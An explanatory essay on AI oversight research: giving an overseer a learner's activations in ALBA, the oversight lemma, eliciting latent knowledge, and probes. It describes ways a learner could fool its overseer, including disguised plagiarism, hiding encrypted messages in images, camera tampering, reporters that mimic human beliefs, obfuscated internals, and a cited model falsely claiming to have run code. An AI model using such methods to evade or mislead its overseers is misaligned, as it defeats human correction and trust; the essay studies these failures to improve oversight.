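# Giving an overseer access to a learner's activations: what raw internal history can reveal, and what might replace it

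## What does it mean to show an overseer a learner's activations?

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their operators intend, an overseer often has to judge an AI system, called the learner. The overseer can be a person, a model, or people and models working together. Usually the overseer sees what the learner was asked to do and what it did. Showing the overseer the learner's activations means also providing the numbers that the learner's neural network computed while choosing its action.

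In February 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed giving the overseer the learner's "raw computational history", for example the activations of each layer. This was one component of a training scheme he named ALBA. He thought it was better than nothing and expected something else to replace it. The proposal rests on the plausible idea that an overseer who can see how a decision came about will judge it better. It also assumes that the overseer can make sense of the history.

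### Layers, activations and transcripts

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages, and each stage is a layer. A basic layer takes a list of numbers *h*, multiplies it by a table of stored numbers *W*, adds another stored list *b*, and applies a simple non-linear function *f* to the result:

h′ = f(Wh + b)

The new list h′ goes to the next layer. The stored numbers are the network's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The numbers in h and h′ are activations, which the network computes anew for each input.

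Language models have more elaborate layers, but the distinction between weights and activations carries over. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer reads from that list and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Researchers can copy out the activations at any point in this process. Anthropic's *activation oracles* method uses one language model to answer questions about the inside of another, and for this researchers extract activations from several layers of the model under study.

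The raw history of an action is the unprocessed collection of all these activations. A hypothetical model with 60 layers and 5,000 activations per token at each layer produces 300,000 activations for every token, so a 10,000-token coding task would leave a record of 3 billion unlabeled numbers.

A transcript is much smaller than a record of activations, and a person can read it from start to finish. It contains the text the model read and wrote, including any written reasoning and its calls to outside tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter.

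### Training on an overseer's scores

Reinforcement learning is the standard way to use an overseer's judgements to shape a learner's behaviour. The learner takes an action in some situation, or state, and the overseer scores it. A training algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make actions like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats many thousands of times.

Nobody can score every action by hand, so developers commonly use a model of the overseer to do it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning a reward function from the user's feedback, then training a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to do well on that function. This saves labour, but the feedback still has to come from someone who can tell good actions from bad ones.

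The approach is attractive because nobody has to write down what "good" means. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 survey of research problems for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues discussed agents that aim at whatever a trusted human would approve of after time to consider. This aim might be much easier to specify than human values, but they noted that it depends on the assumption that a smarter agent with time to deliberate can adequately oversee a simpler one.

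That assumption matters because the overseer can influence the learner only through the score. If two actions look identical to the overseer, they get the same score, and training can favour the better one only by luck.

### What the overseer might look at

At a minimum, an overseer sees the learner's output, such as a finished essay, a software patch, or an answer to a question. This is enough for many tasks. For example, a person can check a proof line by line without knowing what happened inside the system that wrote it.

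Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought gives the overseer a second kind of evidence. A model that cheats on a programming test may first write that it intends to. But nothing in the way a network operates forces the chain of thought to mention every consideration that affects the answer.

A learner uses its activations to compute every token of its output and written reasoning, but very little of that computation appears in the text. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, whereas the hypothetical model above computed 300,000 numbers to make the choice.

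The size of the record exaggerates the difference, though. The activations follow from the weights and the text so far, so an overseer with both, and enough computing power, could regenerate the entire record. The record helps by saving the overseer work. If the learner recognised a passage from a novel, or computed that a certain line of code would fool a test, the activations probably contain some trace of that intermediate result, so the overseer doesn't have to work it out from scratch.

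*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a conversation in which Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, claimed to have run code when it had not, and repeated the claim when the user asked about it directly. The paper also compares the kinds of evidence available to overseers. A monitor that reads transcripts has only what the model put into words. Written reasoning exposes more of the process, but appears to be getting less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. Methods that translate activations into ordinary language recover only what they can decode, and they sometimes produce plausible descriptions with no basis in the activations. The raw activations are the fullest of these records, but also the hardest to read.

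### ALBA and its auxiliary input

Christiano wanted a way to train systems more capable than any person while keeping each of them under competent supervision. A person cannot reliably score the actions of a far more capable system, so ALBA strengthens the overseers along with the learners, giving every learner an overseer somewhat stronger than itself.

Amplification and distillation alternate. Amplification turns a fast, limited agent into a slower, stronger one. For example, a person might spend an hour thinking about a question and consult the agent thousands of times. The person and the many copies of the agent can reach better decisions together than the agent could alone, but they use thousands of times the resources. Distillation uses this slow, strong system to train a new fast agent that captures much of its ability and needs only a fraction of the resources.

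A(n) is the fast agent at round *n*, and B(n−1) is the overseer made by amplifying the previous agent, A(n−1). One step of training runs as follows.

1. A(n) finds itself in a state *s* and takes an action *a*.
2. The system saves *C*, a record of the computation by which A(n) arrived at *a*.
3. B(n−1) receives *s*, *a* and *C*, and returns a score.
4. The training algorithm adjusts A(n) so that it earns higher scores.

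When A(n) is good enough, amplification turns it into B(n), which oversees A(n+1), and so on up the ladder.

In the third step, an ordinary overseer would compute a score from the situation *s* and the action *a* alone. ALBA's overseer also receives an auxiliary input, *C*. In Christiano's first version, *C* is the raw history.

A weak overseer would do more damage in ALBA than in a single round of training. The argument for ALBA is inductive. If B(n−1) shares the aims of the original human overseer and judges A(n)'s behavior well, then A(n) should share those aims too, and so should B(n), which consists largely of copies of A(n). A bad habit that B(n−1) misses therefore becomes part of the next overseer, which may then reward it.

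Nobody has used ALBA to train a capable system. In the code repository *alba*, paulfchristiano calls the scheme theoretical for now and acknowledges "a number of deal-breaking problems". The code uses mocked-up AI capabilities to pin down exactly how the parts would fit together. The role of *C* is still worth considering, because the difficulty it addresses arises wherever one system scores another.

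### Bad actions that are easier to take than to detect

The overseer B(n−1) is stronger than the learner A(n) and has more time, but it may still fail to notice when the learner does something bad. Taylor and colleagues give two examples, both based on an observation they credit to Christiano, that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

In the first, a learner trains on a library of human novels and is asked to write original ones. By most measures it may be much less intelligent than the human overseer who judges its work. It can still copy an existing novel and reword it by a simple scheme so that a text search finds no match. The overseer would spot the copying at once by comparing the two books, but doesn't know which novel was copied and has to search the whole library for it.

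Suppose the learner looks up old novels in an external database as it writes. With a log of its queries as an auxiliary input, the overseer could see which book to compare with the story and read it in an afternoon, instead of attempting an impossible search. A learner that absorbed the novel into its weights during training makes no such queries. Any sign of where its story came from, if there is one, is in the activations, and someone has to know how to find it.

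The second example, which Taylor and colleagues acknowledge is more artificial, shows that an overseer can't rely on intelligence alone. A learner generates pictures of cats, and the overseer must make sure that it isn't using them to pass secret messages to an outside party. A digital picture stores the brightness of each point as a binary number, and changing the last digit of that number makes no visible difference. In a picture generated as intended, these last digits would be random. A learner that has the outside party's public key (a published code for encrypting messages that only the holder of the matching private key can read) could replace them with an encrypted message, which would also look random if encrypted well. The overseer has the public key but not the private one, so however intelligent it is, it has no effective way to tell the two kinds of picture apart.

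For training, this is worse than an occasional missed message. As Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, points out, the overseer has to give every cat picture the same score whether or not it hides something. The overseer must either reward them all, including those with secret messages, or withhold the reward from honest pictures too. The two cases may differ in the raw history, because a learner that encrypts a message has to represent it somewhere first.

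The Arbital entry also gives a case in which the hidden fact counts in the learner's favour. A learner solves a Sudoku puzzle but outputs only part of the solution, and this partial grid is good if it fits some complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but if it finds a different solution, it can't tell whether the learner's grid can be completed. The entry gives a purer version using a one-way function, such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose an output is good if the function produces it from an input beginning with 111. The learner can instantly produce a good output by applying the function to such an input, but an overseer who sees only the output can't recognise it as good.

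A commenter on the entry distinguished these cases by whether the learner benefits from supplying a proof. In the Sudoku case, the learner can prove its merit by showing the rest of the grid, and it is easy to reward the learner for doing so because the proof would raise its score. With the cat pictures, there is a short proof that a picture is dirty but none that it is clean, and a learner trained for high scores gains nothing by proving that its picture is dirty. Access to activations matters most for this kind of evidence, which training gives the learner no reason to provide.

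In some settings, the overseer could give a low score to anything it fails to understand. But many useful actions work for reasons that are hard to discover, and a rule against them would lose much of the value of a capable learner. The rule is also hard to apply, because the overseer foresees some consequences of any action and misses others, so there is no clear line between what it understands and what it doesn't. The plagiarised novel would pass anyway, because it looks like a good, comprehensible book to a reader who has never seen the original.

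### The oversight lemma

The oversight lemma is an argument that a strong overseer is enough, and it shows exactly what *C* has to supply. For a given state, let U(a) be how good action *a* really is by the standards the overseer is trying to apply, and let B(a) be the overseer's score. The lemma requires three assumptions.

1. The overseer scores sincerely: B(a) is its best estimate of U(a), given everything it has taken into account.
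2. Training works: the learner picks the action with the highest expected score.
3. Nothing in the learner's information predicts the overseer's errors. If E<sub>A</sub> stands for an expectation based on everything the learner has computed, then E<sub>A</sub>[U(a) − B(a)] = 0 for every available action.

By the third assumption, E<sub>A</sub>[B(a)] = E<sub>A</sub>[U(a)] for each action, so ranking the actions by expected score is the same as ranking them by expected value. The learner picks the action with the highest expected score, which also has the highest expected value. Arbital states the third assumption as a requirement that B be an efficient estimate of U relative to the learner. "Efficient" has roughly the sense it has in finance, where a price is efficient if a trader can't predict which way it is wrong.

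Nearly everything depends on the third assumption, which does not follow from the overseer being smarter. An overseer can know more than the learner about almost everything and still lack the one fact that matters, because the learner came across it while choosing this particular action. For example, the learner that copied a novel has computed something that implies the score will be too high.

Suppose the learner can write an original story worth 6, which the overseer correctly scores at 6. It can also rewrite an old masterpiece, which is worth 0 as original work, but the overseer doesn't recognise it and gives it 9. A learner that picks the highest score submits the rewrite. Even if the overseer would judge 999 out of 1,000 possible stories perfectly, it might end up rewarding the remaining one every time, because the learner selects for high scores rather than choosing at random. If the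 overseer's score for an action a is its true value plus an error, B(a) = U(a) + e(a), then searching for the highest B is partly searching for the largest e. The harder the learner searches, the more the overseer's average accuracy overstates its accuracy on the action the learner chooses.

This can happen without the learner planning to deceive anyone. If the learner happens to write in a style that leans on remembered passages, and that style scores well, training could strengthen it without the network ever representing the overseer or its blind spots. An overseer that looked only for signs of hostile intent would therefore find none.

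The lemma also shows how to repair the gap. If the overseer and the learner start from the same prior beliefs, and the overseer takes into account everything the learner computed along with whatever else it knows, then the third assumption follows from the law of iterated expectations. By this law, a less-informed party's best guess of what a better-informed estimate will be is the same as its best guess of the quantity itself. In symbols, E<sub>A</sub>[E<sub>B</sub>[U(a)]] = E<sub>A</sub>[U(a)]. Christiano calls what the scheme needs "adequate oversight", and on this reading an overseer is adequate for a given learner when its score reflects everything the learner noticed that bears on the value of its action. In a later post, *Towards formalizing universality*, he tried to define a question-answering system that is better informed than any particular simpler computation, which is a more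 general form of the same requirement.

This is the case for *C*. If the overseer lacks something that the learner computed, give it the computation.

### Christiano's two reservations

The lemma requires the overseer to take the learner's information into account, not just to have access to it. Christiano's first reservation was that current models are opaque. An overseer who receives three billion numbers and can't interpret them will give the same scores as one who never received them, so the same errors will remain. In 2016 there were few tools to help. Taylor and colleagues describe early techniques for visualising what a network had learned, and others that fitted a simple approximation around a single decision to show which features of the input had mattered. They thought such work was a good first step, though it did not yet deal with highly capable systems that might manipulate their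 supervisors. The raw numbers are no easier to read today. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, still describes activations as "opaque to a human reader", though it also introduces a tool that translates them into words.

A related complaint in the Arbital entry is that an overseer must understand something about the learner's mental architecture to benefit from seeing its thought processes, and that a solution relying on weaker assumptions would be preferable. A method for reading one kind of network may be useless for another.

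Christiano's other reservation is that training can alter the record itself. Once the overseer reads *C*, the score depends on *C*, and the training algorithm will strengthen whatever raises the score. The same weights produce both the action and the activations, although the lemma treats the activations as neutral evidence of how the learner chose. Training will therefore reinforce a change in the weights that leaves the action unchanged but alters the activations so that the action looks better. The plagiarising learner would come under pressure to go on copying novels with activations that resemble those of an original author.

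## Can everything the learner noticed be recovered from its activations in principle?

An overseer with the learner's weights and full input can regenerate the raw history, so having a record of it saves work but adds no information. The overseer may still be unable to use the information it has. For example, the product of two large primes determines the primes, but someone who sees the product may never find them. The oversight lemma requires a score that reflects what the learner computed, so the record's usefulness depends on how much work it takes to derive that score from it.

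### The query model

In March 2016 Christiano studied this problem in a query model, where theorists measure a computation by how many times it consults a function O and ignore all other work. O's answers look random. Nobody can predict its answer to an input without querying it, and the only way to find the input that produced an answer is to try inputs one by one. The overseer is stronger than the learner in that it can make more queries.

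In a small case, the learner receives a 3-bit string x, such as 101, and must reply with a 30-bit string y. By the standard the overseer is trying to apply, y is worth 0 if it equals O(zxx) for some 24-bit string z, where zxx means z followed by two copies of x. A cheating learner picks any z, uses one query to get O(zxx), and outputs the answer.

The overseer sees only x and y. Since y looks like any other random string, it passes the checks the overseer can run, although its true value is 0. To find the cheat from y alone, the overseer has to try values of z until one produces y, and there are 2<sup>24</sup> possible values, or about 16.8 million. An overseer that can make 1,000 queries, a thousand times as many as the learner, has about one chance in 17,000 of finding the right z. If x has 10 bits and the other lengths grow in proportion, z has 80 bits. The search then covers about 10<sup>24</sup>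 possibilities, while the cheat still takes one query.

This changes if the overseer has a list of the learner's queries. The list has one entry, a 30-bit string ending in 101101. The overseer repeats that query, gets y, and gives the learner a score of 0.

The overseer can't learn everything about y from the list. At most 2<sup>24</sup> of the 2<sup>30</sup> possible outputs have the forbidden form, so a learner that picks y at random, without any queries, will pick a worthless output about once in 64 attempts. The overseer can't detect this from the empty query list. But the learner couldn't have known either, and the lemma only requires the overseer to take account of what the learner computed.

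### A complete trace that nobody can read

The query list is easy to use because it shares a notation with the rule: the overseer looks for a string that ends in xx, and the list contains strings. Activations have no such notation. When a network reproduces a novel, anything in the record that corresponds to remembering the book is probably a pattern across many numbers. The record doesn't contain a call to a function named "look up novel" or a line with the title.

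A reader may be unable to find information even in a complete record. Suppose a program stores a customer's age, 47, as two numbers that add up to it, such as 812 and −765. Each time it handles the age, it picks a new pair with the same sum and stores the two numbers far apart among thousands of others. A complete log of the program's memory includes every pair, but a reader who doesn't know which numbers to add won't find the age.

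That reader could still study the program's code to learn which numbers belong together, but in the worst case this fails too. Most cryptographers believe, on unproven assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, that someone could scramble any program, including a neural network, so that no observer with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's account of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that Christiano founded, treats this as a fatal problem for any method that examines only the finished weights and has to work in every case. An overseer with such a network's weights, input and every activation could be no better off than one who saw only the output.

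This is a claim about what a deliberate scrambler could do, and it gives no reason to expect the same result from ordinary training. But a network can be hard to read even if no one has scrambled it. Christiano pointed to an asymmetry between the learner and the overseer. Training shapes the learner's internal representations to serve its task, and later layers develop alongside earlier ones, so they learn to use whatever code the earlier layers produce. The overseer has to interpret this code from outside. Making the code easier for the overseer to understand doesn't improve the learner's performance on the task, so training doesn't favor a readable network over an unreadable one that performs equally well.

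The learner also has a better signal to work from than the overseer does. Over millions of training steps, the training algorithm compares the learner's outputs with a target and adjusts the learner's internal code until the outputs improve. To translate that code, an overseer needs a comparable signal for when a translation is right. It can check translations against what it already knows on easy questions, but it has nothing to check them against on the questions for which it needs the activations.

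### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines what happens when developers train the translation anyway. Latent knowledge here means facts that a model's computation depends on but its output doesn't show.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an imaginary building, the SmartVault, with sensors and machinery that protect a diamond. A model called the predictor takes a camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One may stop a thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage is the same in both cases, so people rate both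 plans equally.

The predictor could only get the footage right in the second case by computing something about the screen, and in this sense it "knows" about the tampering. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has no formal definition of knowledge and relies on informal signs of it. For example, a feature of the computation should track the fact reliably, and the predictor should make better predictions because of it. The paper also considers only plain questions about the physical world whose answers leave little to dispute, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

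Developers could try to extract this knowledge by attaching a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter would read the predictor's internal computation and answer questions in ordinary language. They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope it still answers correctly in scenes people can't judge.

At least two very different reporters would do well in this training. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes them by assuming, for simplicity, that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probability depends on certain others. The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag". One reporter, the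 direct translator, searches the predictor's variables for the point that holds a diamond and sets the human's variable accordingly. The other, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

When people judge every training scene correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. When people make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. If a plan fools people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

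If the reporter is a human simulator, an overseer that asks about the activations gets only the opinion it would have formed by watching the footage. This differs from confabulation, where a decoder adds details that have no basis in the activations, because the answer is what a careful and honest observer would believe. Testing the reporter on more questions that people can answer can't show whether it is a human simulator, because a reporter that says what the learner noticed would also pass.

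### Better answers to train on

Christiano and colleagues tested possible remedies in a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a coherent situation in which that training would produce a bad reporter. A single plausible failure, even an unlikely one, was enough to reject a proposal, because the researchers wanted a method that would work however training shaped the predictor.

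The builder might start by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool human observers, and then supply the true answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90, and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer therefore makes errors in training, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, doesn't. This second reporter would still miss an attack that relied on something no person understands, such as an unknown physical effect in the camera's transistors.

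If human understanding is the limit, AI assistants might extend it by speeding up science until people understood whatever the predictor had learned. The breaker objects that explaining these things to people could take much more computation than learning to predict them. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, produced the predictor's picture of the world because that picture fits the data. The authors compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with a model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. They think it very plausible that the explaining model would take significantly more computation to train. They count this as a failure because they want a method that adds only a little to the computation needed for training.

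The builder can also skip the science and search directly for the change to the human's Bayes net that gives the best predictions. People would adopt the new net and use it to label the training scenes. But the net that predicts best may have no variables for diamonds or robbers, so someone who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still not know how to answer the question about the diamond. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls the task of matching such a net to human concepts *ontology identification* and focuses mostly on it.

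They don't think a mismatch of this kind is necessarily hopeless. If aliens who were simulating our universe gave us their code, working out which parts corresponded to people and tables might take far less time than discovering the code ourselves. The right correspondence might be obvious once someone found it. But the authors couldn't say how people would recognise it for an arbitrary net, so they had no way to train a reporter towards it.

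### Penalties for the wrong kind of reporter

Since the answers may not separate the two reporters, the training score could also include a penalty that depends on how the reporter works.

A penalty on complexity may favor a direct translator over a human simulator only if the predictor is small enough. The translator has to define human concepts in the predictor's terms, which could take less than the whole model of human reasoning that the simulator has to contain. But the translator may grow with the predictor, while the simulator stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor the simulator could be simpler. If the predictor works with physical fields, for example, the translator may have to define atoms in terms of fields, molecules in terms of atoms, and solid objects in terms of molecules before it can count the people in a room.

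A penalty on computing time is more promising. The predictor has already worked out what is happening in the vault, and the direct translator can reuse the result, while the human simulator has to do the human's reasoning from scratch. This advantage disappears if the human's reasoning about the training scenes is fairly easy. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't rule out a set of training scenes difficult enough to make honest translation faster, and leaves this as an open direction for research.

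They also considered a penalty on how far into the predictor's computation the reporter has to read. The predictor will often compute that a theft happens before it computes what the camera shows at the end, so a direct translator could stop reading early, while a human simulator has to read until the footage is computed. In the breaker's counterexample, a careful thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if he is sure that nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it isn't yet settled whether he will take it. A reporter that stops reading as soon as either the truth or the human's belief is settled therefore finishes sooner than one that waits for the truth.

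Comparing answers across many scenes could expose some human simulators. If two scenes are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, something is probably wrong. But a bad reporter could give answers that look consistent to people. The authors expect there is always some way to do this, but they aren't sure it would take less computation than honest translation. They describe this argument as far from watertight.

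In the January and February after the report appeared, ARC offered prizes for new proposals from other people and received 197. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, for proposals that survived every counterexample it had listed so far. It then described new counterexamples to these proposals.

One group of proposals would look inside the reporter. A human simulator must contain something like a model of human thinking, so another AI might be able to use the reporter's activations to predict how people behave, and training could penalise the reporter whenever this worked. The counterexample is an obfuscated human simulator, which gives the same answers but scrambles its internal workings so that they are useless for any other purpose. The reporter then becomes hard to interpret, which was already the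 problem with the predictor.

Other proposals would limit which of the predictor's activations the reporter can see, in the hope that it could still find the truth but not work out what a person would believe. This is difficult if the predictor doesn't store each kind of fact in a fixed place. For example, it might keep a list of claims in some internal language, with each claim's position depending on the order in which the claims arrived. A reporter that could see only a few positions would then be unable to answer most questions, while one that could choose where to look can fail in the same way as the reporter that stops early in the careful thief example.

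Another proposal, similar to ALBA's series of gradually stronger agents, is to train a series of increasingly capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and require each reporter to differ only slightly from the one before. Training might produce the direct translator for the first predictor, which is simple, and keep producing it for later ones because a small update is easier than a switch to simulating people. The breaker imagines a predictor that acquires a completely new way of making predictions but gives it little weight at first, so the predictor itself changes gradually. The translator still needs a whole new part to interpret the new method, and it may be easier to add a human simulator for that part. The resulting reporter would answer honestly about some of the predictor's reasoning and repeat human beliefs about the rest.

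These counterexamples don't prove that the problem is unsolvable, and they aren't estimates of how often real reporters would fail. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists that works in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Christiano and his coauthors found it plausible on its face that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor already understands the scene. Some researchers expected this to happen in practice. Others thought developers could avoid the problem by relying for a while on weaker systems whose work people can check piece by piece. The counterexamples show most strongly that a reporter's high accuracy on questions people can answer doesn't establish that it is reading the facts from the activations.

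### An overseer that knows what the computation knows

Christiano had tried a more general approach in January 2019. In *Towards formalizing universality* he asked what it would mean for an overseer to know everything the learner's computation knows. The definition has to cover computations that never express a belief in words, so he began with ways of attributing beliefs to them. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113327, and would have output 0 if the number were composite, an observer can say the program "knows" 113327 is prime. If a program plays chess, an observer can assume it is trying to win and infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth.

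Different methods will attribute different beliefs to the same computation, and Christiano didn't try to choose between them. The overseer has to be better informed than the computation according to every reasonable method. Roughly, a method is reasonable if it doesn't do the difficult computation itself. For example, it would be unreasonable to credit a program that always outputs "yes" with a proof of every true theorem, because the method would have to find the proofs itself.

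To define "better informed", he used the viewpoint of someone who compares the two. Let E<sub>B</sub> be the overseer's expectations, E<sub>C</sub> the expectations attributed to the computation, and E those of the person comparing them. Let Φ stand for a piece of information about E<sub>B</sub> and E<sub>C</sub>. The overseer *dominates* the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple Φ,

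E[X | Φ(E<sub>B</sub>, E<sub>C</sub>)] = E[E<sub>B</sub>[X] | Φ(E<sub>B</sub>, E<sub>C</sub>)]

In words, whatever the person learns about the two sets of beliefs, their best guess about X is what they expect the overseer to believe about X. Suppose the overseer gives a story a 90% chance of being original, while the computation that wrote it implies a 5% chance. If the overseer dominates the learner, someone who hears both figures will settle on 90%, because they trust that the overseer has already accounted for whatever led to the 5%. If the overseer has missed the plagiarism, that person will lean towards 5%, so the overseer doesn't dominate. When the overseer does dominate, no one can predict its errors from the learner's beliefs, which is the condition the oversight lemma requires.

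No fixed overseer could dominate every possible computation, so Christiano allowed the overseer to grow with the learner and to use the learner's computation as a hint. One of his candidates is a debate, in which AI systems argue opposing answers before a human judge, and the debaters share weights and activations with the learner throughout its training. The debaters would interpret the raw history, so the judge wouldn't have to. Because they share the learner's weights, they may be able to use its internal code much as its own later layers do, which would reduce the asymmetry. Christiano didn't think any of his practical candidates was plausibly good enough without additional mechanisms. He also separated whether a debate would reveal enough if the debaters searched perfectly from whether shared weights or interpretability tools would let real debaters search that well.

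How hard the learner's computation is to dominate depends on how it works. If training finds a program that reasons from explicit rules, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", an overseer can test the rules against the training data and follow the deductions. Dominating the computation is harder if the program simulates a room atom by atom. Someone could reasonably say that the simulation "knows" what Alice is doing in the room, although none of its variables refers to Alice. The overseer then needs a bridging hypothesis that connects atoms with people. A correct bridge would explain many facts about people that would otherwise be coincidences, which gives the overseer evidence for it. Christiano hoped that finding the bridge wouldn't be much harder than finding the simulation.

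Christiano worried most about computations that work for no reason anyone can state. In his example, a computation makes forecasts by filling in a large table of numbers according to a mathematical rule. One entry is the forecast, and the others might correspond to facts about the world. The overseer can learn from the record that the forecasts are good, but it also has to work out what the other entries mean and whether to trust them, and there may be no understandable argument for why the method works. He thought a sufficiently sophisticated reasoner could probably manage even this, though he called the discussion speculative.

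Christiano and colleagues' later paper, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, casts doubt on these hopes. If people need far more computation to understand a model of the world than gradient descent needs to find one, translating the learner's model into terms people understand may take too much computation. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that debate and similar schemes would train honest and capable assistants, and concludes that this still wouldn't solve the problem.

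One difficulty with the definition is that it depends on who is doing the comparing. Christiano noted that a debate judged by Alice couldn't satisfy it from his own point of view unless he believed that Alice knew everything he knew. A commenter also objected that nobody can infer a system's beliefs from its outputs without first assuming how the system makes mistakes, so the interpreter decides what the system believes. The definition avoids part of this difficulty by requiring the overseer to do at least as well as every reasonable attribution of beliefs, whichever is right. That helps only as far as "reasonable" has a clear meaning, and Christiano identified that word as the definition's largest source of informality.

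Dominating the activations from a single action may also be the wrong goal. In the case that interested Christiano most, the computation trains a network on a dataset and then runs it on new inputs. Suppose training has strengthened a habit, such as the writing style that leans on remembered passages, and the learner never connects it with the overseer's blind spots. A perfect translation of the activations would describe the habit but not why training had favoured it. To find out why, an overseer has to look at the training process.

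### Explaining a network from its weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) includes watching the training process in its current programme. It describes its work as theoretical research on "formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior". *Returning to ARC*, a post by its returning executive director, calls the plan to find such explanations and use them to detect misalignment "an ambitious bet". ARC's overview proposes recording structure as training adds it to the weights, and using these records to estimate how often the finished model would do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. The records are also meant to get around obfuscation, because someone who had watched the weights form might already have the explanation even if nobody could unscramble the finished weights. The director, speaking only for himself, believes that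 any probe that has to withstand an adversary needs this kind of monitoring.

"Mechanistic" has no precise definition here, but the working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. In the overview's example, a whole number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value over the numbers up to 2<sup>30</sup>, which is a little over a billion. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds 520 with +1 and 480 with −1. Estimating by sampling means assuming that the rest are similar, which gives 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the two values should balance and is corrected only for the numbers checked, which gives 40/2<sup>30</sup>, or almost exactly zero.

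The mechanistic estimate is only as good as the argument it starts from. ARC holds that when such an argument fails, it fails for some structural reason, and that adding this reason will repair the estimate. A model might behave well on every input anyone has tried and still behave terribly on a rare one. Mechanistic estimates are attractive for safety because they might detect such a failure even when it never appears in a sample, which sampling can't do.

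So far the method works on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of the basic layers described earlier. ARC's approach starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates summary statistics of the activations, such as their mean and variance, layer by layer through to the output. For wide networks with random weights, the paper shows by theory and experiment that this is substantially more efficient than running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Because the weights are random, the network contains no learned structure to explain. Its inputs also follow a simple mathematical distribution, unlike those of a deployed language model.

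Extending the method to trained networks requires a way to identify what training has added and express it in a form the estimator can use. Researchers at ARC suspect this form will be some kind of short description of the process that produced the weights. According to the overview, they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

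Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of the programme closest to the overseer's problem. If an overseer understood why a model normally gets good results, it might recognise a result that looked good for a different reason. For example, it could distinguish a story that scored well because it was original from one that scored well because it was an old story in disguise, even if the overseer had never seen the old story. Nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the author can't say how it would work. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to explain why models perform well.

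## What can a simple classifier detect in activations?

Nobody can yet translate a learner's whole raw history, but an overseer with one specific question, such as whether the learner is reciting something it memorised, may not need a translation. If the activations differ in some regular way between reciting and composing, a small program called a probe can learn the difference from examples, and nobody has to understand the rest of the record.

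### Fitting a linear probe

The simplest kind is a linear probe. A developer builds one in four steps.

1. Collect examples of the learner at work, and label each one 1 if it has the property in question and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Run the learner on every example and save its activations at one chosen layer, often near the middle of the network. This gives a list of numbers *a* for each example, either from a single token or as an average over all of them.
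3. Find the list of weights *w* and the single number *b* that bring the score s = sigmoid(w·a + b) as close as possible to the labels.
4. Choose a threshold, and treat any score above it as an alarm.

Here w·a means multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), turns any number x into a number between 0 and 1. If a toy layer has three activations, a = (2, −1, 3), and the probe has w = (0.5, 1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, then w·a + b = 1 − 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the score is about 0.73. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so the probe raises an alarm. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations.

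A difference-in-means probe is quicker because it skips the fitting. The developer averages the activations of examples that have the property, subtracts the average for those that don't, and scores a new case by how far its activations lie in the direction of the difference.

A linear probe uses labeled examples to learn which activations matter. If a program stored a customer's age as two numbers that add up to it, a person reading the program's memory would miss the age. A linear probe could recover it, provided the program always stored the two numbers in the same places. Trained on enough customers of known age, the probe would put equal weight on those two places and almost none on the others. If the program kept moving the numbers, no fixed set of weights would work.

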